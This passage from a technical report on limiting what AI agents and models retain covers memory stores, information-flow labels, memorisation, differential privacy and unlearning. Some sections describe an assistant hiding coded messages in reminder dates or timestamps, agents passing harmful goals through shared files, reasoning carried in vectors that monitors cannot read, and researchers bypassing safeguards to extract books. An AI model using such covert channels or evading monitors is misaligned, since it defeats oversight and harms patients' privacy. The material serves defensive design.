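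Updating a fact in an agent's memory can leave the old value behind. Park, Yoon and Lim (2026), in *Transfiver*, compared two ways of dropping the old value, using three small open models. They tested 44 cases from a public set of long conversations in which a user stated a fact and later replaced it. When they left the old entry out of a single prompt, it came back on the next turn in 31 of the 44 cases. When they marked it as retracted in the memory itself, it never came back. But the retracted entry stayed in the store, and the models could still report the old value in 14 to 17 cases when asked, so a hospital that wants the old value gone has to overwrite it.

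A hospital can also require approval before the agent uses what it has saved. In *PerMIT*, content from tools, web pages and files enters memory freely, but the model that plans the work sees only a handle that stands for it. Before the content can reach that model or a sensitive tool, a person or another model must approve it on a confirmation screen that shows the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction. Each approval covers one exact value and one tool but does not expire, so the agent can reuse the value in later tasks. The proofs in *PerMIT* limit what stored content can do but not how much is stored, so the hospital needs a separate limit on size.

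| Step | Hospital's control | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Write | One function sets reminders, and its program rejects anything off the list | Constrain |
| Store | The program keeps patients' records apart and deletes each one after its date | Constrain the store; inspect backups |
| Retrieve | The program takes the patient's identity from the open appointment | Constrain |
| Update | A new reminder overwrites the old one | Constrain the store; inspect backups |
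| Approve | A nurse confirms reminders for sensitive clinics | Inspect the log; trust the nurse's judgement |

### A reminder that carries at most 15.5 bits

The 13-bit reminder in the first section had no field for the clinic. Suppose the hospital adds one, and lets each record hold one of 365 dates, 16 clinics and eight types of follow-up. The number of possible records is

365 × 16 × 8 = 46,720, and log₂ 46,720 ≈ 15.5 bits.

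By the bound on retained bits, one such record can pass on at most about 15.5 bits of everything the patient said, however the model behaves. A free-text note of 500 characters has far more room. There are 95 printable characters on a standard English keyboard, so the note can carry

500 × log₂ 95 ≈ 3,285 bits,

which is about 212 times as much.

With an agreed code, a misbehaving assistant could still use the 15.5 bits to spell "HIV" in a single reminder, because there are only 17,576 three-letter strings. A nurse would notice at most an odd appointment. The hospital can reduce the number of bits by having the program calculate the date from the type of follow-up, for example six weeks after an operation. The assistant then chooses only the clinic and the type, which gives 128 combinations, or seven bits. Even an honest reminder for the HIV clinic reveals a diagnosis to anyone who reads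 it, so the hospital has to control access to the store as well as limit its size.

The assistant can carry more information by using several records. Ten records in a fixed order can carry 155 bits, and 212 can carry as much as the free-text note. One reminder for each of 2,000 patients can carry about 31,000 bits, or just under 4 KB, so the program should cap the number of open reminders for each patient. It also has to limit the data it adds itself. If the store records each reminder's arrival time to the nearest second and the assistant controls the timing, the timestamp can carry another 16.4 bits, because a day has 86,400 seconds. That is more than the reminder itself carries. Recording only the day removes this channel.

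The typed record has no room for some facts that would be useful to the clinic, such as that the patient is deaf and prefers text messages, that her daughter interprets for her, or that she should bring her blood-pressure readings. Staff can enter these in the patient's record, which the hospital keeps anyway. If the assistant could write there too, the 15.5-bit limit would do little to restrict what it passes on.

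Keeping too little can also lead to wrong decisions, particularly about permissions. Suppose the hospital lets a head nurse export data, and she passes that permission to the assistant. If the hospital later withdraws hers, the assistant should lose its own, unless the hospital had also granted it directly. Before the withdrawal, a list of current permissions would be the same with or without that direct grant. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) proves that a memory that always decides such cases correctly for N people or agents may need at least N(N − 1)/2 bits for each permission, or 190 bits when N is 20. If optional grants, such as the hospital's direct grant to the assistant, are equally likely to exist or not, a memory that retains 95 of those 190 bits will be wrong at least 11% of the time on average.

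Choi and colleagues also tested four open models on 16 pairs of cases that needed opposite answers. With a short extract of past events, the models got both answers right in no more than two pairs. When the researchers added a trusted decision on the current request, the models got 15 or 16 pairs right. The hospital should therefore keep permissions out of the assistant's memory, in a separate ledger that the assistant consults each time. Choi and colleagues warn that a cap on tokens doesn't by itself prove a limit on information. At about 17 bits a token, a 256-token extract can hold more than 4,300 bits.

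### Labels that follow data into memory

Typed records work for reminders, but some agents have to store whole letters or search results for later use. Information-flow labels can control this data. Each piece of data has a label showing who may read it and whether it came from a trusted source, and a program checks the label before the data goes anywhere. Microsoft's FIDES and Google DeepMind's CaMeL, two research systems from 2025, apply this idea to agents.

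Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe how FIDES works. If a nurse asks for a summary of a letter, it does roughly this:

1. A tool fetches the letter, which has a label naming its permitted readers and marking it as untrusted.
2. If the label is stricter than that of the conversation so far, FIDES puts the letter in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name.
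3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the letter and writes the summary into another variable.
4. The summary takes on the labels of everything that went into it. If Anna, Ben and Carla may read the letter, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read a lab report, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.
5. When the planning model passes the summary to a tool, FIDES puts the real text back and checks its label against the tool's policy.
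6. If the tool saves anything, the saved item inherits the labels of the call and of whatever the tool read.

FIDES can also restrict the second model to a fixed format. It ranks formats by how much information they can carry, from yes-or-no answers up through choices from a list to free text. A policy might let an untrusted letter determine whether a follow-up is due, which takes one bit, but not the wording of a message. The typed reminder limits storage in the same way.

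Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, describe CaMeL as a stricter separation. One model turns the user's request into program code before it receives any outside data, and a second model interprets that data but cannot change the code. Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it. Every tool has its own policy, so the guarantee depends on people writing each policy correctly. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, add that CaMeL's plan can't depend on what a tool returns. A FIDES agent can look inside a variable, but the conversation then takes on that variable's label, which restricts what the agent can do afterwards.

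FIDES tracks labels through a single agent run. For data that outlasts the run, *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* argues that systems should require labels on every write to memory, because data otherwise leaks between sessions by default. *AgentKernel* (2026) explains that a single label for a whole session, which combines the labels of everything the session has touched, soon marks all of it as both untrusted and secret, making most of the memory unusable. AgentKernel instead labels each item separately and keeps items private unless somebody shares them.

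*MemLineage* (2026) attaches the label to the memory entry and to later entries derived from it. According to Lin and colleagues, its guarantee holds only while the score linking an entry to its source stays above a threshold, so a summary might lose the label if it rephrases a letter heavily enough. Girrens and Wang's SPA stores each result with its label and shows later planning models only a description, such as "invoice from Acme". SPA restores the content with its original label when a checked plan needs it.

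Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES can enforce explicit secrecy, which stops secret data from passing directly into a public place. The proof treats the model as deterministic and doesn't cover timing or what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. If the assistant looks up counselling services only after letters that mention drinking, someone who can see which tools it calls may guess what a letter said, even though none of the text has leaked. An agent can therefore satisfy explicit secrecy and still fail the first section's definition of retaining nothing. Costa and colleagues considered noninterference too restrictive because it would in effect ban any tool that might write to a public place once the agent had used one that might read something secret.

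### What labels cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
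| FIDES with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four settings, task completion fell from 84% for the ordinary agent without checks to 50% for FIDES. The checks stopped every attack that used instructions hidden in outside data, including 152 that had succeeded against the unchecked agent. Part of the drop in completion occurred because the model handled variables poorly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Both models are now old, and completion may fall less with newer ones.

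Carrying labels across tasks also greatly reduced the share of tasks the agent completed. In Girrens and Wang's tests on AgentDojo, it completed 53.0% of tasks without label checks and 29.0% with them. On a version in which later requests reuse earlier results, it completed 62.5% without the checks and 35.3% with them. Attacks succeeded 0.0% and 0.2% of the time. The checks had only a small effect on the reuse of stored results. When an earlier result was available, the agent retrieved it for later requests in 95.4% of cases without the checks and 89.9% with them.

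Designs that commit to a plan in advance also have drawbacks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that CaMeL needs a written description of every tool's output format to perform reasonably well, because its planner has to write code for data it hasn't seen. The paper describes this as a modest, one-time job. *PerMIT* cites a worse result from the AgentDyn benchmark, in which CaMeL completed none of the tasks whose requirements changed along the way.

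Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also built FIDES, argue that such comparisons are unfair, because the labelled agent has to finish without human help while the scores for the ordinary agent assume that a person would approve every risky step. They suggest counting how many approvals an agent needs. With their agent, Prudentia, a person can confirm once that an email containing ten jobs is trustworthy, and the agent can then do all ten without asking again. FIDES needed up to 1.9 times as many approvals as Prudentia, which also completed up to 9% more tasks when no approvals were allowed. Prudentia has no such shortcut for releasing private data, because whether that is allowed depends too much on the situation.

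These figures probably overstate the losses for a hospital worried about retention. Girrens and Wang attribute their losses mainly to the checks that keep untrusted data from driving important actions, and FIDES hid data in variables only when it was untrusted, whether or not it was secret. Neither paper reports the losses from secrecy labels alone.

### State that people can read and state they can't

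Labels and typed fields work only if a program can tell one stored item from another. An agent can also carry information forward as vectors, which have no fields to check.

| Form of state | Size | Can a person read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Text notes | Whatever the program allows | Yes, though they may omit or encode things |
| A transformer's KV cache | Grows with every token | Not directly |
| Vector in a recurrent or state-space model | Fixed by the design | No |
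| Reasoning carried in vectors | Set by the design and the number of vectors kept | No |

A recurrent model reads text one token at a time and updates a block of numbers that stays the same size no matter how much the model reads. State-space models, a modern relative, work similarly. A block of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits, or 8 KB, whether the model has read ten words or a whole discharge letter. Nobody can tell what the numbers mean, but the provider can still limit what the model retains to 8 KB by copying only the block to the next session and erasing everything else.

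Even with a fixed size, the block has more than 4,000 times the capacity of a typed reminder. The best compression programs need roughly one bit for each character of English, so 8 KB could in principle hold an entire 40 KB request. An administrator would also struggle to correct a single fact in the block. Lin and colleagues describe MemT-1.0, a system that stores memories by updating a matrix, and note that a correction would require evidence of which updates produced which memory.

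Readable text has the opposite weakness, since it seems to show everything but may not. Lin and colleagues report that Zhu and colleagues gave a model the same visible text with either a saved cache or a new one computed from the text. The model sometimes made different decisions, because the saved cache carried traces of the context in which the system had built it. Text can mislead even without a saved cache. The browser agents described earlier wrote that they would keep a fact private and then revealed it through their actions, and a list of reminders can contain a message hidden in its odd dates.

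The same question arises about the reasoning a model does before it answers. Most current models write out their intermediate steps as text in a chain of thought, which a monitor can read for signs that the model plans to misuse its memory. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that transformers have to write out their steps on sufficiently hard tasks because they have no other place to keep long reasoning. They also warned that this opportunity for monitoring is fragile, because training can make the text a less reliable guide to what the model is doing and some designs pass vectors instead of words from step to step.

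Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of dependent computations a model can perform without writing anything readable in between. It measures how much hidden reasoning a design allows. In a transformer with 80 layers, the chain runs through 80 layers before the model must produce a token. If the model instead fed its own vectors back 1,000 times before writing a word, the chain could run through 80,000 layers. An agent that saved those vectors between visits would carry reasoning about patients that no monitor could read, although the hospital could still limit how many bytes the agent saved.

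### Testing for undeclared state by replay

A supplier might say that its assistant remembers only what is in the reminder store. Park and colleagues set out a test for claims of this kind. They call the underlying requirement history sufficiency: if two histories leave the same saved state behind, no later input should be able to tell them apart. The hospital could run the test as follows:

1. Let the assistant handle some invented patients.
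2. Save the model's weights and everything the supplier declares as state, in this case the reminder store.
3. Load both into a fresh process on a clean machine.
4. Send the original and the restored assistant the same new request many times, and compare how often each answer or action occurs.

If the supplier lets the tester fix the random choices, the two copies' next states should also match exactly, as should their scores for each possible next word. The tester can then find in one run a difference that would otherwise take hundreds of samples.

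A mismatch suggests that something outside the declared state affects behaviour. It could be an unlisted cache, a hidden window of earlier conversation, or a program that translates inputs and stores data of its own. But processors may also round numbers differently from one run to the next, which can cause a mismatch without any hidden state. Lin and colleagues cite experiments by Xu and colleagues in which storing the KV cache at lower precision changed when a model refused requests. If the supplier saves a compressed copy of the state, the restored assistant may behave differently for that reason alone.

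A match is less conclusive. The test can't detect a log that the assistant never reads, because the log doesn't change its answers. It also can't detect a message hidden in the declared state, since the odd dates survive the restart like any others. If the supplier has trained the model on patients' letters, the test will miss that too, because both copies have the same altered weights. And it will miss a trace that affects only certain requests if the tester never sends one. If 3,000 randomly chosen requests show no difference, up to about 0.1% of requests from the same pool could still get different answers, at the 95% confidence level.

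The tester must also cut the restored copy off from outside storage. If both copies can reach the same shared folder, both will read the notes the assistant left there, and the test will pass. Lin and colleagues describe work by Das and colleagues, who gave agents harmful goals and then disabled their memory. Some of the agents passed the goals on through shared files. Agents that are meant to be isolated from each other could also communicate this way. A limit on memory must therefore cover every place the agent can write to, including the calendar and any websites it can edit.

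When Park and colleagues saved and reloaded the state, the same entries appeared in all 44 cases. This shows that the store survived the restart, but comparing full distributions of answers would be a stronger test. Their saved copy also left out each entry's source, its importance and how often the system had used it. The replay test is still a form of inspection, but unlike reading the store, it can reveal state that nobody thought to list.

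### Keeping a history without keeping the data

A hospital that finds a wrong reminder will want to know where it came from. Lin and colleagues propose that an authorised auditor should be able to trace every entry back, through any summaries and merges, to the event that first produced it. This history is most reliable if nobody can alter it. *Mi-Memory* (2026), by the Darwin Agent Team, includes a version that keeps an assistant's memory in text files under Git, which programmers use to record every change to a file. Anyone with access can then see what changed and when. But Git also keeps earlier versions, so if a patient asks for information to be erased, deleting it from the current file leaves it in the history.

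The hospital can avoid most of this conflict by recording how entries depend on each other but not what they contained. Lin and colleagues note that these records needn't keep the deleted content. A record could state that entry 7F3 came from entries 2A1 and 9C4 on 3 May, and that a nurse deleted it on 4 June.

The identifiers have to be random. If they were plain hashes of the content, anyone could hash all 46,720 possible reminders in a fraction of a second and see which one matched. The labels on cached blocks are open to the same guessing attack.

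Summaries make erasure harder, because the contents of a deleted letter may survive in the assistant's notes about it. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) presents LinEra, which extends crypto-erasure to these notes. LinEra counts everything the model could see while writing a note as a source of that note. Deleting any of these sources also makes the note unreadable, even to a thief who later steals the whole store and its current keys. The proof of this relies on standard cryptographic assumptions and covers only contents that LinEra encrypts and whose sources it has recorded.

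This kind of erasure can destroy much unrelated memory. Lin and colleagues summarise a test in which the researchers deleted 1% of the turns in ten long conversations.

| What the model saw when it wrote each note | Notes erased | Question-answering score before and after |
|---|---|---|
| A whole session | 73.0% | 27.8 to 13.8 |
| Four turns | 3.8% | 31.8 to 30.7 |

Smaller notes gave better answers even before the deletion. If the hospital's assistant summarised a whole day on the ward, one patient's erasure request would remove the summary for everyone. The request would remove only that patient's notes if the assistant wrote a separate note for each patient and saw only that patient's data each time.

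Backups can reverse an erasure. If the hospital restores last week's copy of the memory after a fault, it also restores everything that patients have had erased since then. Lin and colleagues require a restored memory to reflect later deletions and changes of access. The hospital therefore needs to store a list of deleted identifiers apart from the backups and apply it before the assistant reads the restored memory.

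## Limiting what training leaves in the model's weights

When a patient asks the hospital to erase a reminder, the hospital can find the entry and delete it. It can't do the same with letters used to train a model, because training spreads information across billions of weights and nobody knows which ones hold a given letter. It is much easier to keep the letters out of the weights and check that they stayed out.

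### Checking that the weights haven't changed

Ordinary serving doesn't change the weights, and the provider can enforce this by denying the server program write access to the weights file. The provider can also check the file with a hash such as SHA-256, which reduces any file to a 256-bit code. If the hash is the same before and after a day's requests, the weights are the same, because nobody knows how to make two different files with the same SHA-256 code. Hashing a 140 GB model at 2 GB a second takes 70 seconds.

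If a model's weights file has the same hash at the end of a day as at the start, the file has retained nothing from that day's requests. The check covers only the hashed file, so it would miss a second set of weights loaded by the server or a change to the copy in GPU memory. A hospital that runs an open model can do the check itself, while one that uses a provider's secret model has to trust the provider's result. The hash also can't show what training had already put into the weights.

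Some ways of using a model change its weights on purpose:

- Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a customer's examples. The hash is then supposed to change, so a change no longer signals a problem.
- Continual learning keeps training the model while people use it, so any request can leave a trace.
- Test-time training adjusts the weights to one request before answering it. If the server restores the original weights afterwards, the hash can confirm that it did. If it keeps the adjustment, it has retained something from the request.

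Fine-tuning often leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones, called a LoRA adapter. Even a small adapter can hold a lot of text. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured about two bits per parameter on one model with 1.5 billion parameters, and describes its figures as lower bounds. At that rate, an adapter with 10 million parameters could hold 2.5 MB. A 40 KB hospital request compresses to about 5 KB at one bit per character, so the adapter could hold about 500 such requests.

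### How much a model can memorise

Researchers say a model has memorised a text when training has encoded that text in its weights. Memorisation is hard to measure with ordinary writing, because a good model can predict much of a sentence it has never seen. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues avoided this problem in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) by training small models on random data, which have no patterns to learn.

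Morris and colleagues trained models on sequences of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704. A model that has learned nothing about a sequence needs all 704 bits to encode it, while one that predicts every token correctly needs almost none. They measured memorisation as the total reduction in bits across all the sequences, and increased the number of sequences until this total stopped rising. For a model with 6.86 million parameters, it levelled off at about 25 million bits, or 3 MB.

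The average was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra space went unused. These figures are lower bounds, because a better training method might store more.

If the same rate held, a model with 70 billion parameters could memorise about 31 GB, slightly more than a year of the hospital's text. That is a long extrapolation from models with at most 20 million parameters. The only firm limit is the size of the model's file, 140 GB.

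Other methods give lower estimates. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found about two bits per parameter for factual knowledge, falling to 0.7 when the weights were rounded to four bits. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) had small models memorise random labels and estimated about 0.8 bits per parameter. The estimates differ by a factor of more than four, but all of them imply that a model could store a great many letters.

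Commercial models train on far more text than they could memorise. At the estimated 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with eight billion parameters could hold 3.6 GB, while Morris and colleagues put the training text of one such model at about 7 TB. They found that once a model's capacity is full, further training text makes it learn general patterns and memorise less of each example. They predict that for an average example in a modern training set, a standard test can't determine whether the model trained on it.

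That test, called membership inference, checks whether the model predicts a text unusually well. It can succeed even when the model won't reproduce the text. In some of the experiments by Morris and colleagues, it scored 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while attempts to extract the same data recovered nothing. So even if a supplier reports that nobody could make the model recite a letter, the weights may still hold a trace of it.

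### Passages recovered from production models

An average is a poor guide to how much a model memorises of texts that appear many times in its training data, such as famous novels. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that memorisation varied widely from book to book. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 3.1 models appeared to have memorised most of several books, and a few in full.

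Commercial models have safeguards against reciting books, but these don't always work. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues gave four such models the opening of a book and asked for the rest (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words, in the right order. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, they recovered 95.8% of the book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1, which refused to continue after the first chapter. Gemini and Grok complied with a plain request, but the researchers had to bypass the safeguards of the other two.

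The researchers used different settings for each model, so the figures aren't a ranking of the companies. They chose mainly books that an open model was known to have memorised, yet most attempts recovered 10% or less. As a control, they tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and couldn't get even the start of it. The long passages therefore very likely came from the weights.

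Fine-tuning can bring out text that a model's safeguards normally hold back. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, fine-tuned three production models on a writing task and tested them on 81 copyrighted books that weren't in the fine-tuning data. The longest passage the models reproduced verbatim was more than 460 words. Before fine-tuning, the longest from GPT-4o was 26 words.

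The study's best-known figure, that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, is much weaker evidence. Cooper, who also worked on the study with Ahmed, accepts that the long runs are real. But in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026), Cooper points out that the figure counts any match of five words, pooled over 100 attempts at each passage, whereas the field normally requires about 37 words. The prompts also contained detailed summaries, which could give away the wording.

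Cooper also objected that the study had no controls. A later version reports two and includes a breakdown that supports much of the criticism about length. When the models had been fine-tuned on one author and tested on others, 76.6% of the words counted as reproduced were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. There were large exceptions, such as Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, 68.9% of which GPT-4o reproduced in runs of 50 words or more.

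A discharge letter that appeared once among trillions of tokens would be much harder to recover than a famous novel. The risk is greater if the hospital fine-tunes a model on a few thousand letters and repeats them several times. To test whether the model memorized them, the hospital would need a comparison with similar letters that were not used in training, because a model can also reproduce text by copying it from the prompt. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) shows that when a prompt already contains the text, capable models reproduce passages they never trained on about as often as passages they did.

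### Whether the weights contain a copy

In two copyright cases in November 2025, European courts reached opposite conclusions about whether a model's weights can contain a copy of its training data.

In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, decided on 4 November, the photo agency Getty sued the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* explains that Getty dropped its claim about copying during training after witnesses testified that the training took place on servers outside the UK. Getty still argued that the finished model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the UK. The High Court in London disagreed. According to Mondaq's *U.K. High Court Issues First Major Ruling On Generative AI And IP*, the court held that an infringing copy must at some time have consisted of, contained or stored a copy of the work, and that the model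 never had.

A week later the Regional Court in Munich ruled against OpenAI and for GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, in a case about the lyrics of nine German songs. Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich* reports that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics when a user simply asked for them. OpenAI argued that its models hold statistical patterns rather than texts. Intellepedia's *When Chatbots Sing Songs AI Outputs and Copyright Liability* reports that OpenAI also argued that the parameters stay fixed after training. The court held that lyrics stored as probability values still count as a reproduction, and that GEMA didn't have to show where in the model they were. It also rejected OpenAI's defence under the EU's exception for text and data mining. Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law* explains that the judges thought the exception covered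 temporary analysis but not lasting copies inside a model.

Neither ruling is final. Mondaq's *Getty Images v. Stability AI* reports that Getty received permission to appeal on 16 December 2025, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* places the Court of Appeal hearing in 2026. Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also appealed, arguing that the Munich court misunderstood how the models work.

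The Munich court took this view again on 31 July 2026, in GEMA's case against the music generator Suno. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which also store an inexact version of the original. Mondaq's *GEMA v. Suno* says the court's concern was whether a simple prompt could retrieve the work. Suno has said it will appeal.

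The two 2025 rulings differ partly because the Munich judges had seen ChatGPT produce the lyrics, whereas Getty had dropped its claims about Stable Diffusion's output before judgment. American courts haven't yet decided the question. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) expect them to find a copy only where the work is straightforward to extract. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of the American cases the article discusses, though he had no clients when it was published.

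The hospital shouldn't judge whether a model retains a letter by how easily the letter can be extracted. A court may be less likely to rule that the model contains a copy if extraction is hard, but a letter that takes an expert a week to extract is still in the weights. The rulings also don't decide how data-protection law applies to patients' information in a model.

### Training with differential privacy

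Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. It works by changing the training procedure, roughly as follows:

1. Draw a random batch of examples, giving each the same small chance of selection.
2. For each example, compute its gradient, which indicates how to change every weight so that the model predicts that example better.
3. Clip each gradient. If its length exceeds a fixed limit, scale it down to the limit, so that no example can pull harder than any other.
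4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add random noise in proportion to the limit.
5. Change the weights by the noisy average, and start again with a new batch.
6. At the end, calculate a bound on how much all the steps together could reveal about one example.

The bound consists of two numbers, ε (epsilon) and δ (delta). Let M be the training procedure, D and D′ two training sets that differ in one record, and S any set of models that training might produce. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

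Pr(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

for every such D, D′ and S. If ε and δ were both zero, the model would be equally likely to turn out any given way with or without the record. That is the first section's condition for retaining nothing, but such a model would also learn nothing. Larger values allow more learning and more retention.

Suppose someone thinks a record is equally likely to have been in the training data or not, and then studies the model. With ε = 2, and ignoring δ, studying the model can change the odds by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4. Even odds can become at most 7.4 to 1, a probability of 7.4/8.4, or about 88%. Someone who started at 1% could reach about 7%. These limits hold whatever method the person uses and whatever else they know.

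### VaultGemma's guarantee and its cost

Google trained VaultGemma, a model with one billion parameters, with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, and describes the model as the largest open model trained this way at the time.

The noise had a standard deviation of only 0.61 times the clipping limit, which would not hide one example very well in a single step. The random selection adds a lot of protection, because each sequence is unlikely to be in a given batch and an observer can't tell which steps used it. The training data came to 13 trillion tokens, or about 12.7 billion sequences of 1,024 tokens each. Each batch held about 518,000 sequences, so a given sequence had roughly a 1 in 24,500 chance of being in any one batch.

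The guarantee applies to a single sequence rather than to a person or a whole document. One of the hospital's 10,000-token requests would take up about ten sequences. Ignoring δ again, the bound for ten sequences is ε = 20, which allows the odds to change by a factor of about 485 million. A whole request would therefore have almost no proven protection, although an actual attacker might still learn little. Repetition weakens the guarantee in the same way because each copy counts separately, and Google's sampling could include a document up to seven times.

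Google also tested VaultGemma for memorisation by giving it 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and comparing the next 50 tokens it produced with the original. VaultGemma never reproduced the original continuation, even allowing for differences of up to 10%, while every earlier and later Gemma model in the comparison sometimes did. Even if the samples had been drawn purely at random, zero matches in a million would be consistent with a true rate of up to about three per million, so the test supports the proof but couldn't replace it.

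The privacy came with a large loss in quality. The table gives scores in per cent.

| Test | VaultGemma (1 billion parameters) | Gemma 3 (1 billion) | GPT-2 (1.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, school science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a passage continues | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

GPT-2 dates from 2019. The comparison with Gemma 3 somewhat overstates how much privacy reduces performance, because Gemma 3 is a newer design and VaultGemma was trained on Gemma 2's data. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured the factual accuracy of longer answers. VaultGemma scored 43.2% on AI topics, compared with 51.9% for Gemma 3, and 39.5% on science, compared with 50.4%. Privacy limits can be expected to reduce factual knowledge, because a limit that suppresses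 one patient's diagnosis also suppresses a fact that only a few documents mention.

A hospital is more likely to fine-tune an existing model than to train one, and it can apply the same method to the fine-tuning alone. It should make the patient the protected unit by clipping the combined gradient of all of a patient's letters. Google's team warns that this protects only the fine-tuning data, not what the original model had already memorised. The guarantee also depends on correct training code, and nobody can confirm ε by looking at the finished weights. The proof covers only the method, so if a supplier did the training, the hospital has to trust that the supplier followed it.

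### Removing a record after training

The surest way to remove a patient's letters from a model that has trained on them is to retrain it from scratch without them. For a large model, this is too expensive to do for each deletion request. Training even a small model, VaultGemma, took 2,048 of Google's specialised chips.

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) describes an exact method that takes less computation. The developer divides the data into shards, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. To remove a record, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. The hospital could do this with 20 adapters on one base model, keeping all of a patient's letters in the same shard. One erasure request would then require retraining only one adapter. But 20 requests from randomly chosen patients would affect about 13 of the 20 shards,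 so the method avoids less retraining as requests accumulate. Each adapter also learns from fewer letters, and the server has to run several adapters for every answer.

If the hospital can do without the adapter, deleting every copy of it is an even simpler exact method. This removes everything learned during fine-tuning, provided that the base model's hash hasn't changed.

Approximate unlearning adjusts the model's existing weights. A typical method trains the model to give the unwanted text a low probability, while also training it on other text so that it doesn't get worse at everything else. This takes little compute, but the information may stay in the weights even if the model stops producing the text.

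Several experiments suggest that unlearning often leaves information in the model's weights. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested unlearning methods designed to keep the model useful. On average, the models retained 21% of the content they were supposed to lose. When the researchers rounded the weights to four bits, a routine way to save memory, the figure rose to 83%. The unlearning had changed the weights so slightly that rounding undid much of it. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger fine-tuned models on some of the facts they had unlearned, and the models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on the others.

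Ordinary safety training has the same weakness. Liu and colleagues found that the base version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters readily reproduced books, while the version trained to follow instructions hardly did. Fine-tuning the second version on Haruki Murakami's novels restored most of the other authors' text. A test of unlearning should therefore include rounding and further fine-tuning, though a model that passes may still fail against an untried method.

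### What a certificate of unlearning can state

A dishonest provider can also cheat on the tests. *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents ways to pass the main kinds of verification while keeping the information. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2022) shows that training with and without a given record can lead to practically the same weights, because other examples can push the weights in almost the same direction. A provider could use this to write a false training history that leaves the record out. The weights alone can't prove that a provider has removed a record, so a certificate has to describe the process that produced the weights.

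| Statement in a certificate | How an outsider could check it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The provider deleted the adapter and left the base model unchanged | Compare the base model's hash; there is no way to rule out other copies of the adapter | Inspect the hash; trust the deletion |
| The provider retrained the model without the record | Repeat the training with the same data, code and random numbers, and compare hashes | Inspect if the provider allows it; otherwise trust |
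| The result is within a stated ε and δ of a retrained model | Check the proof and the code | Constrain, if the proof covers this type of model |
| The model passed a set of unlearning tests | Repeat the tests | Inspect the results; trust that the information is gone |
| The model holds nothing about the patient | No known method | Trust |

The statement about ε and δ adapts differential privacy to deletion. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) introduced this adaptation in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, with proofs for linear models. The mathematics doesn't carry over easily to large transformers.

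Nobody can certify the last statement even after perfect retraining, because other records may contain the same facts. If a patient's letter is removed but her sister's letter mentions the same inherited disease, a model trained on the sister's letter can still connect the family with the disease. The hospital has to search the training data for such mentions before it retrains the model.

A certificate should also give the hash of the new weights and the date they went into service. Without these, a provider could truthfully certify a retrained model but keep answering the hospital's requests with the old one.

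## Proving to outsiders which software handles a request

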